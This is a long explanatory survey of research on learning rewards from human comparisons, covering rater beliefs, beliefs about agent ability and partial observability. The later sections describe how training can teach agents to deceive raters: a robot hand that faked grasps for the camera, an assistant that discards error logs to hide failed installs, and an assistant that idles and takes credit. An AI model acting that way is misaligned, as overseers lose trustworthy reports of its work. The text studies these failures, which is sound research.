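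Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so that corner had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0. One rater thought the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it valued the other corners highly too. Both raters compared short random walks and made the errors that the standard rule predicts. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. After about 15,000 comparisons, its typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

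That is a lot of comparisons for a grid with 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. The researchers had made the problem harder by removing every pair of walks that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when they instead made all the walks end in one cell, which spares the rater from having to predict what comes next. The benefit was greatest when they multiplied the rater's value estimates by up to 8, which otherwise slowed learning considerably.

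### Expectations learned as rewards

Most reward-learning software assumes that raters choose by partial return, so it has no V to account for their expectations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes what happens when raters choose by bootstrapped return instead. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward for each state is the rater's V for that state plus a constant. The robot is then rewarded for reaching states that are useful only as a way to reach other states, even if the rater's beliefs are correct.

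In the main example, a robot moves between three states. It waits in a lobby, where each attempt to leave succeeds, say, one time in a hundred. It then enters a corridor, where it earns −1 per step and can either stay or go on to a prize worth 100 before returning to the lobby. Always going for the prize averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the corridor is 5 instead of −1. Staying in the corridor then appears to earn 5 per step, while going for the prize appears to average about 1.03. The robot therefore stays in the corridor and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

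This example is deliberately sensitive, because the robot can rarely revisit the prize but can stay in the corridor indefinitely. Some video games have the same structure. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### What the theorem requires of raters

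The rater's beliefs about the future can be arbitrarily wrong, but they have to stay the same across comparisons, because the theorem uses a single π and P for all of them. If a rater believes in the morning that the row wraps around but no longer believes it by the afternoon, there is no single V for the algorithm to find. Watching segments can change a rater's beliefs, since seeing the robot bump into the wall would strongly suggest that the row doesn't wrap around. Marklund and Van Roy leave this kind of learning to future work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, and notes that earlier research on imperfect humans assumes their policy never changes.

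Axiom 2 also requires that, in the future the rater imagines, the starting state doesn't affect the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. This excludes a rater who thinks one wrong turn could trap the robot in a bad place forever. The theorem therefore doesn't cover beliefs about irreversible accidents, which are some of the beliefs that matter most for safety.

The comparisons also have to be varied. The proof uses all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including ones the environment would never produce. Real data will always cover fewer sequences, and if it contains nothing like the two loops, the algorithm may be unable to distinguish the rater's goals from the rater's expectations.

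Raters have to choose in a way the model can represent. The method still works if they ignore the future and compare partial returns, because the value function V can be zero everywhere. It also works if they compare regrets and have correct beliefs, because the algorithm then learns advantages, which lead to the right behaviour. But if they compare regrets and have false beliefs, Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the models they compare, which assume partial return, regret or bootstrapped return, reliably recovers the goal.

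It isn't clear which case real people belong to. The raters in the delivery-van study gave some weight to the value at the start, whereas bootstrapped return predicts they would give it none. But the study provides little evidence about how people with false beliefs choose.

Another difficulty arises in the elf study, where a plan shows where the elf intends to walk but not whether she slips. Participants' beliefs about slippery ground therefore affected how they judged the steps shown, whereas in the bootstrapped-return model, beliefs affect only how a rater judges what happens after the segment ends. If two plans both reach the cookie and a rater prefers the longer one, an algorithm using this model will probably infer that the rater dislikes walking near edges.

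### Why behaviour alone is not enough

An older argument seems to rule out what the Alignment Theorem achieves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an algorithm that is given only a person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs, so that π = p(R). Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, since a planner can produce π whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone doesn't exclude any goal.

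Suppose someone steers the robot left from cell 2. They may want the treasure and think the row wraps around, they may like cell 1, or they may want to avoid the treasure. More generally, if the pair (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and gets every decision exactly wrong.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, (−p, −R) is hardly more complex than (p, R), since it only adds two minus signs. It also takes very little extra code to describe a person who wants to do whatever they happen to do. A believable account of someone's goals and biases should take much more, because it has to specify how strongly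 each bias acts and when, though this is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the minus signs add too little complexity for simplicity to rule out (−p, −R).

Watching people in more environments can help if they act optimally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that learned rewards carry over to new environments if the dynamics of the observed ones differ enough. But if people may be irrational, more observations can still leave their goals ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't learn these from observation alone.

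The Alignment Theorem is compatible with this argument because Axiom 2 is such an assumption. It excludes a rater who always picks the future they like less. The algorithm would learn the reverse of such a rater's goal, and further answers would never reveal the error. The axiom also limits the rater's mistakes to predictions about what happens after the segment.

When a person demonstrates a task, for example by steering the robot left, the algorithm learns what they expect to be good. Someone comparing two segments has seen where the robot ended up and can react to that, even if they expected something else. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating a person's goals from their beliefs may therefore need weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations.

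### A winning lottery ticket

Results are informative, but they also depend on luck. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, a bad decision that can turn out well. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand, so that buying it loses 0.90 on average. A rater should prefer buying a winning ticket to buying none if they are judging the outcome, but not if they are judging the decision.

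Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate these two kinds of judgement by defining a further score:

change in expected return = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

As before, V\* is the optimal value. If each action has only one possible outcome, this score is the negative of regret. Otherwise, regret averages over the action's possible outcomes, while the change in expected return uses only the outcome that occurred.

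| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 99 | 99 | 0.90 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.90 |

A rater who goes by the change in expected return is almost certain to prefer the winning ticket to keeping the money, while one who goes by regret prefers keeping the money with a probability of 0.71. Bootstrapped return also counts what happened, but it leaves out the value at the start and uses the rater's own estimate of the future.

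Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and on how the researchers present the question. The delivery-van game couldn't test this because it involved no chance, so the two scores made identical predictions.

An algorithm that misinterprets what raters are judging can make a dangerous mistake. Suppose a shortcut gains 3 points on 99 trips out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other, for an average loss of about 7. Raters who judge outcomes will prefer the shortcut to the ordinary route, worth 0, in about 94 comparisons out of 100. An algorithm that treats these preferences as judgements of decisions will estimate that the shortcut is better by nearly 3 points.

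Raters need to know the odds to judge decisions, and a rater who disregards luck can also disregard evidence about how the environment works. Suppose that in one segment the robot in cell 1 pushes left against the wall and stays where it is. If the mistaken rater judges the decision, they find no fault with it, because they think pushing left leads to the treasure. If they judge the outcome using their own value estimates, the score is −1 + V(1) − V(1) = −1, a wasted step, however wrong V may be.

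### Estimating what the rater believes

Another approach is to infer the person's false beliefs explicitly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, using people's actions rather than their comparisons. They assumed that people act almost optimally for the dynamics those people have in mind, and searched for the dynamics that make the actions most probable.

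To tell goals apart from mistakes, the algorithm first learns from tasks whose goals are already known, so that strange actions have to come from strange beliefs. A single task isn't enough, because the algorithm could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the target. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain different behaviour. The algorithm can then use the learned beliefs to infer unknown goals in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, this recovered accurate rewards where a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. Estimating goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

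Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which they fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game. The software used these dynamics to guess the intended effect of each command, then took the action that would have that effect in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

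Researchers could adapt this approach to comparisons by first asking raters to compare segments for a goal the researchers have set. Any systematic errors would show what the raters believe about the dynamics. The raters would then compare segments by their own goals. However, Reddy and colleagues' method used at most seven adjustable numbers to describe the dynamics in its continuous tasks, and describing a rater's beliefs about a large piece of software would take many more.

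Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate a rater's goal and false beliefs together from ratings of a robot's behaviour. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, and an algorithm may conclude that the owner wants it to go there and get stuck. In their model, the rater imagines the best policy given their understanding of the robot, and rates the robot by how closely it follows that policy. This resembles a rater who judges regret with false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy found that the goal may be unrecoverable in that case unless the algorithm models those beliefs.

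Gong and Zhang tested their method on a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some simulated raters thought the robot's up and down commands were swapped, and others thought all four directions were rotated. The method recovered the true reward better than methods that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct, and those methods could infer the opposite of the raters' real preferences. It also did better in a study where a robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. But the method needs the robot's true dynamics and a list of the features that might matter to the rater. It too depends on a normative assumption, which is that raters judge by the best policy they can imagine.

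Some false beliefs do more damage than others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* simulated people who underestimated how often a move would go astray, and inferred their goals from their actions as if their beliefs were correct. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in their beliefs, but much faster in some environments than in others. The change in their behaviour caused by the false belief predicted the reward error better than the size of the belief error did. If this also holds for comparisons, a rater's mistake about a part of the environment that never affects their answers should do little harm.

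The algorithm's model of the dynamics can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that can't observe the state directly and has to estimate it using an inexact model of the dynamics. Errors in the model distort the estimated states, which changes what each segment appears to contain, so the learner can infer the wrong reward even when the rater understands the dynamics correctly.

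## Must the rater know what the trained agent will be able to do?

If the agent still has choices to make after the action a rater is judging, the rater needs at least a rough idea of how well it will make them. Dandekar and colleagues' example of the road along the cliff edge shows why. Suppose the cliff road takes ten minutes and the inland road twenty, and the rater considers a fall as bad as 1,000 minutes of driving. For a car that falls once in 1,000 trips, the cliff road is as bad as 11 minutes of driving on average, so it is better than the inland road. For a car that falls once in 20 trips, it is as bad as 60 minutes. The two roads are equally good at one fall in 100 trips. A rater who knows the roads, the physics and their own goal perfectly may still not know which clip to prefer if they don't know roughly how often the car will fall.

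Reinforcement learning textbooks have a similar example, in which a robot crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and one time in ten it moves at random. One algorithm learns what each action would be worth if the robot always chose the best move afterward, so it sends the robot along the edge, where it sometimes falls. Another learns what each action is worth given the random moves, and takes a longer, safer path. A rater who assumes a perfect agent makes the same mistake as the first algorithm and favors the edge, even though this robot scores worse there.

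### A model with an imagined agent in it

The regret model builds this assumption in, because it values every action as if the agent will behave optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the policy the rater imagines the agent will follow. Call that policy B, and let Q_B and V_B be the counterparts of Q\* and V\* for an agent that follows B. The rater's score for a segment is

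score = the sum, over the steps of the segment, of Q_B(state, action) − V_B(state)

Each term is the advantage of an action under the imagined policy. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, the model is the same as the regret model. Bootstrapped return also accounts for an imagined policy, but only for the time after the segment ends.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between a safe action and a risky one, where the better choice changes at a probability of 0.5. Simple rewards give the same threshold. Suppose the safe action ends the task with a reward of 0, while the risky one leads to a second choice, where the right action earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. If the rater thinks the agent will get the second choice right with probability q, the risky action is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it is better than the safe one when q is above 0.5.

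Both actions start in the same state, so V_B cancels. Under the standard rule, a rater who imagines a perfect agent prefers the risky action with probability 0.73, while a rater who thinks the agent will succeed three times in ten prefers it with probability 0.40.

A rater who thinks an agent always succeeds, when it succeeds only 60 percent of the time, is badly mistaken but still prefers the better option. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.51 and the rater estimates 0.49, the rater prefers the worse option, but the agent loses only 0.02 by choosing the safe option.

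### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. They compare the rater's belief with an ideal belief, one that would lead training to the best policy the agent can learn. If the two beliefs differ by d, the trained agent's return is at most d/(1 − γ) below that policy's return, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 10d when γ is 0.9 and 100d when γ is 0.99.

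The argument bounds the agent's total loss by adding up its losses at each step. The loss at each state the agent visits is how much worse its action is than the one the best learnable policy would take, assuming that policy makes every later decision. If the agent loses at most d at every step, its total loss is at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). The agent was trained to take the actions that the rater's beliefs favoured, so any loss must come from errors in those beliefs.

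The last step of the proof replaces the value under the ideal belief with the value of the best learnable policy. This step is valid if the ideal belief accurately describes that policy, but Dandekar and colleagues say they do not derive the belief from the policy. If a belief counts as ideal merely because it leads to the right policy, the bound can fail.

The safe-or-risky choice is a counterexample. Suppose the agent can learn to get the second choice right nine times in ten. Any belief above 0.5 leads it to take the risky action, so a belief of 0.51 would count as ideal. Now suppose the rater's belief is 0.49. With a γ of 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.018 under the ideal belief and −0.018 under the rater's, so d is 0.036 and the bound allows a loss of 0.36. But the rater's belief leads the agent to play safe, which loses 0.72. The rater's error is 0.738 when measured against the accurate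 belief of 0.9, and the bound then holds easily.

A corollary that sets d to the largest error in the value of any action has a smaller problem, because two such errors can add up at a single decision. For example, one road might be worth 10 to the agent and another 8.2. If the rater underrates the agent's driving on the first road by 1 and overrates it on the second by 1, the roads seem worth 9 and 9.2. The agent learns to take the second road and loses 1.8. With d = 1 and γ = 0.2, the corollary would allow a loss of only 1.25. Singh and Yee prove in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* a bound of 2d/(1 − γ) for any agent that chooses actions by approximate values, and the corollary needs the same factor of 2.

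With an accurate ideal belief and the extra factor, small misjudgements of ability still can't do unlimited damage. But the bound is hard to use in practice. Singh and Yee point out that nobody can calculate their bound without already knowing the optimal values, and a developer who wanted to calculate d would have to know how good an agent will be before training it.

### When it is safe to assume a perfect agent

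Dandekar and colleagues also ran grid-world simulations in which they varied how noisy the agent's behaviour was and how noisy the simulated rater believed it to be, setting each to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

| Agent's noise | Return when the rater's belief matches | Did a different belief do better? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | No |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | Yes, believing the agent perfect gave 3.11 |
| 0.3 | −3.70 | No |
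| 0.5 | −7.36 | No |

The accurate belief produced the best agent at three of the four levels. At 0.1, the agent did better when the rater wrongly believed it to be perfect, which fits poorly with a theory that recommends accurate beliefs.

Part of the explanation may be that a slightly clumsy agent often has the same best course of action as a perfect one. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the values of two possible first moves in a small world where going up takes the agent somewhere random moves are dangerous.

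| Share of random moves | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| 10 percent | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| 20 percent | 9.27 | 7.90 |

A rater who assumed a perfect agent would choose correctly for the agent with 10 percent random moves and wrongly for the one with 20 percent. If Dandekar and colleagues' grid world had a similar threshold, that would explain why the accurate belief had no advantage at a noise of 0.1, but not why it did worse. It may have done worse by chance during training, or because comparisons based on a perfect agent are sometimes easier to learn from.

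### Replies a language model cannot back up

Under the belief-based model, a rater's beliefs about a chatbot's ability affect their comparisons only if the conversation continues after the replies being compared. If a reply ends the conversation, Q_B is just the reward for that reply.

But training on one reply also changes how the model answers other questions, so its ability matters for another reason. Suppose a rater compares a reply that gives the correct date of an obscure battle with one in which the model admits it doesn't know. The first is more useful, but if the model guessed the date, rewarding that reply may encourage more guessing.

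Evidence from a different kind of training makes this plausible. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on example answers containing facts that were rare or absent in its earlier training data makes the model more likely to invent answers. The paper proposes estimating which facts the model has learned and training it to say "I don't know" about the rest.

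Comparisons can also be too hard for the model that learns from them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked comparisons by how badly models trained on other comparisons predicted them. Leaving out the hardest ones improved the trained models. A 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64 percent of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81 percent. Reversing the answers to the hardest 40 percent didn't help, which suggests that most of them weren't wrong. So a rater can give a correct comparison that would help a larger model but not a smaller one. Developers can filter out such comparisons afterwards, so the rater doesn't have to know the model's limits.

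### Do people think about ability when they compare?

The raters discussed so far have been imaginary or simulated. Dandekar and colleagues used a driving study to test whether real people's beliefs about an agent affect their comparisons. They recruited 259 people and analysed answers from three groups of 46. One group first watched a video of safe driving, another watched unsafe driving, and the third watched neither. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of driving segments. If the belief-based model is right, people who expect a capable driver should be more willing to accept a risky route.

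The answers of the safe and unsafe groups differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Without ties, 0.31 means the member of the higher-scoring group scores higher about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear from this study whether the safe video raised expectations, the unsafe one lowered them, or both.

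The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This removes guesses, but the videos may have affected which pairs people felt sure about. If so, the groups' remaining answers may be about different pairs, which could explain some of the gap between the groups.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from raters' beliefs about the agent's ability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot from cues in their surroundings. A video of dangerous driving might simply make people nervous about roads. To separate these explanations, researchers could show raters a video of dangerous driving by a car unrelated to the one in training. The belief-based model predicts no effect from this video, but if nervousness is the cause, it should change raters' answers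 just as much.

A survey of drivers also supports the link with ability. Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people how fast they would drive in 24 written situations and how fast they would want an automated car to go. People with little trust in automated cars wanted the car to go slower than they would drive themselves, while those with the most trust wanted nearly the same speed. General caution can't easily explain this, since cautious people should choose a low speed for themselves too. But the researchers only measured trust and didn't change it, so something else that goes with low trust could be responsible.

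An earlier experiment, reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did change what people knew about the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants praised or punished each step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog either crossed the forbidden cells, took a permitted but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. Its first step received an average score of 9.8 from people whose dog had crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had already taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

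People praised or blamed the dog for the same step in the same place, depending on its history. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this by the action's advantage under the dog's current policy, which is close to Dandekar and colleagues' model. This explanation fits the results only partly. A dog's usual step has an advantage of zero, but people punished the dog for repeating it, perhaps because they also had the best route in mind. Also, when raters compare two actions from the same state, the baseline set by the dog's usual behavior cancels out. The experiment therefore shows that people notice what a learner normally does, but it gives less evidence about whether they look ahead to what it will do next.

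### Telling raters what to expect

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to show raters representative examples of what the agent can currently do. But such examples may not reveal ability well, since most moments in a task are easy. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a highway. The better one crashed slightly less often and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Sixty people saw both policies, either in random moments, in a one-minute drive, or in "critical states", where the best action is much better than an average one.

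People who saw random moments rated the two policies about equally. Those who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Only this group was significantly more willing to take the wheel from the worse policy than from the better one. Participants didn't compare segments, but the result suggests that raters judging the cliff road should see how the car handles sharp bends near an edge, which footage of an ordinary drive might not include.

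One viewing may not be enough either. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers in a simulator lost trust in an automated car as soon as it failed, but fully regained it over time. They may have forgotten the failure, or reasonably updated their view as the car kept driving well. If they forgot, raters who work for weeks would need reminders.

A harder problem with showing current behaviour is that the agent is supposed to improve. Suppose it now gets the second choice in the safe-or-risky task right three times in ten, but could learn to get it right nine times in ten. A rater who accurately judges the agent's current ability prefers the safe action. If training follows that preference, the agent stops reaching the second choice and never gets the practice it needs. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for feedback on current behaviour has the same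 limitation. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and always choosing the safe action can be such a policy. Collecting new comparisons as the agent improves lets raters revise their beliefs, but only about situations the agent still reaches.

Influencing raters' beliefs also raises an ethical question. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration, which brings raters' beliefs closer to the agent's real abilities, from manipulation, which steers raters towards the answers a developer wants. The same video of careful driving can calibrate or mislead raters, depending on whether the car really drives that way. Genuine footage can also mislead them if the developer leaves out the failures.

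The grid world with a noise of 0.1 is a hard case for this distinction, because a false belief produced the better agent there. A developer who cared only about the return would have a reason to tell raters that the agent was perfect. Under the theory, deceiving raters can count as an improvement if a belief is ideal because of the policy it leads to. If a belief is instead ideal because it is accurate, deception can't bring raters closer to it, and the last step of the proof is valid only under this reading.

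## What if the rater sees only part of what the agent did?

In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using comparisons from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The raters knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't tell from that angle whether they were seeing one. OpenAI reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

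Raters who miss part of what happened have to guess the rest, and training then favours behaviour that leads to favourable guesses. The agent can learn to hide its failures if the raters are too trusting, or to waste effort proving its successes if they are too suspicious. An algorithm can sometimes correct for this if it has exact information about what the raters couldn't see.

### Guessing what happened

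Lang and colleagues describe such a rater mathematically. Call a whole course of behaviour, from start to finish, a *run*. The rater doesn't see the run s itself, only an observation o, such as a video from one angle or a log file. They then form a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they give to each run that might have produced o, and score what they saw by the return they expect:

score(o) = the sum, over all possible runs s, of B(s | o) × G(s)

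G(s) is the true return of run s. The rater's answers follow the standard rule applied to these scores. A rater who sees everything gives probability 1 to the run that happened, so the model becomes the ordinary one.

The learning algorithm usually has a complete record of each run and treats the rater as if they had seen it too. It therefore infers, for each run, the score of whatever the rater saw, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs(s). Two runs that look the same to the rater get the same G_obs, even if one succeeded and the other failed.

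Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF leads to the policy with the highest J_obs, which is the one whose behaviour looks best to the rater on average.

In this model, raters know their own goal and the agent sees everything. The belief B can be accurate or badly wrong. (*RLHS* (2025) addresses the separate problem of raters who mispredict consequences.)

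### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues work through the case of the assistant that hides an error message. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for general computing. A successful installation gains the user 10 points and a failed one loses 5. If the assistant installs CUDA normally, the log records success or failure. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log records a success but shows nothing if the installation fails. Or it can stop after installing the driver, in which case the log also shows nothing about CUDA. The user dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so a hidden failure carries an extra penalty r.

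If the installation succeeds half the time and r is 1, a user who sees a silent log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The user therefore values a silent log at ½ × 0 + ½ × (−6) = −3.

| Assistant's choice | True average | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 0 | −3 |
| Install and log errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 2 | 3.5 |

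Discarding errors is the worse way to install CUDA, but it looks better to a user who sees only part of what the agent did. That user prefers a run that failed silently to one that failed openly with a probability of 0.88. The probability would be 0.27 if they knew what had happened in both runs.

The two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks like −5, and a silent log looks like −s(5 + r), where s is the user's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. Training therefore favours hiding whenever

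s < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 0.83. A user who thinks silent logs conceal a failure 80% of the time is already suspicious, but their answers still teach the assistant to hide errors. If the user hated hidden failures more, with r = 5, the threshold would fall to 0.5. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with different penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding to open installation exactly where the formula predicts.

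### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

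*Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs.

*Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower J.

The assistant that discards errors shows deceptive inflation. Half its runs fail, and each failure looks 3 points better than it is, so its average overestimation error is 1.5. Open installation has no overestimation error. Lang and colleagues call the policy deceptive, whether or not the assistant intends anything, because it systematically produces false beliefs and gets a better score by doing so.

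Overjustification is less obviously bad because it leaves the rater better informed, but it takes time or effort that could be better used. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss next steps with the supervisor.

The main theorem covers cases where partial observation leads training astray, assuming that the same run always produces the same observation. If one policy has the highest J_obs but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but doesn't have the highest J_obs, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

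The proof is short. At least one of a run's two errors is always zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side rises. The right side must rise too, so either the average overestimation error rises or the average underestimation error falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has fallen. In the CUDA example, the left side rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely because of overestimation.

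The theorem doesn't quantify how much return the agent gives up, which can be a lot or very little. Raters can overestimate even the best policy, as in an example from Lang and colleagues. In another example, the agent learns to hide bad luck or gives up return to reveal good luck.

### Too much suspicion, too much trust

Making the rater more suspicious stops the hiding in the CUDA example because attempting the installation was the right choice. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver, because stopping is worth 0, while an open attempt is worth −3.5 on average and a hidden one −4.4.

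To a user with a suspicion of 0.9, stopping looks worth −5.4 because it always leaves a silent log. An open attempt looks worth −3.5, and a hidden attempt about −3.9. So the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly, even though it fails nine times in ten, because a visible failure looks better than a silent log, which the user suspects is hiding a failure. This is overjustification, since the learned policy removes the best policy's underestimation error of 5.4, but its true value is 3.5 lower.

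Less suspicion doesn't help either, so no level between 0 and 1 leads to the right behaviour here. Below the threshold of 0.83, the assistant hides its attempts. It never learns to stop, because hidden attempts occasionally produce a visible success, and when they fail, the log looks the same as if the assistant had not tried.

In the other installation example, silence can hide a success instead of a failure. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a silent log can mean that NumPy installed without trouble or that the assistant never tried. The assistant can also produce a long log that records success, but the user would rather not see such a log. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log is worth 5 − r, and a failure is worth −1. Suppose r is again 1 and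 the installation works half the time. The user's *trust* is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log is silent.

| Assistant's choice | True average | How it looks at a trust of 0.9 | How it looks at a trust of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, log only errors | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install, with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the trusting user, the assistant learns to do nothing and take the credit. With the suspicious user, it learns to produce the long log, paying half a point on average to prove something the user didn't want proved. If the installation works with probability p, the switch comes at a trust of

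(p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 here. On neither side of it does the assistant learn the right behaviour, an ordinary quiet installation. When that succeeds it looks the same as stopping, and when it fails it looks worse. Lang and colleagues' simulated agents followed this formula too, except in four cases where they produced long logs and the formula predicted that they would stop.

Lang and colleagues show that raters sometimes can't fix this by answering more cleverly. A householder who judges three plumbers on the first day has the same problem. The first plumber fits a proper joint, which lasts for decades but leaks at once one time in ten. The second fits a cheap seal, which never leaks on the first day but fails within a year. The third leaves the pipe leaking every time. If the householder's answers favour dry floors, the cheap seal gets the highest score. If they favour wet floors,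 the third plumber does. The householder can't tell a proper joint from a cheap seal when the floor is dry, so no pattern of answers ranks the proper joint first.

### When the algorithm knows what the rater missed

The standard algorithm goes wrong partly because it assumes that the rater saw everything. It could instead use the rater's actual belief B and look for returns that would explain the rater's answers given that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that even then, several goals can fit the answers equally well, however many comparisons the rater makes. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the algorithm can learn only an average of their values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Raising one value and lowering the other can leave that average unchanged.

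A small case makes this concrete. An assistant can free up disk space by deleting the user's backups, worth −10, or by deleting junk files, worth 6. Either way, the user sees the message "space freed". The assistant can also leave the disk alone, which is worth 0 and produces no message. The user thinks the two kinds of deletion equally likely, so their belief matrix B is

| What the user sees | Backups deleted | Disk left alone | Junk deleted |
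|---|---|---|---|
| "Space freed" | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| No message | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each row by the true returns (−10, 0, 6) gives a score of −2 for the message and 0 for no message. The returns (6, 0, −10) give the same scores, so a user who loved losing backups and hated losing junk would give the same answers. Even an algorithm given the exact B can't tell these two users apart. If it infers the wrong returns, the assistant deletes the backups.

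The two sets of returns differ by (16, 0, −16), which B turns into (0, 0). The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that B turns into zeros. The algorithm can rule out some of these changes, because the return of a run has to be the sum of the rewards for its states. Let Γ be the operation that adds up rewards along each run. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every set of returns that a reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the *ambiguity*. A set of returns fits all the rater's answers if and only if it differs from the true returns by a member of this overlap, plus a constant. In the disk example, each outcome is a separate state with its own reward, so im Γ contains every set of returns and doesn't rule out any changes.

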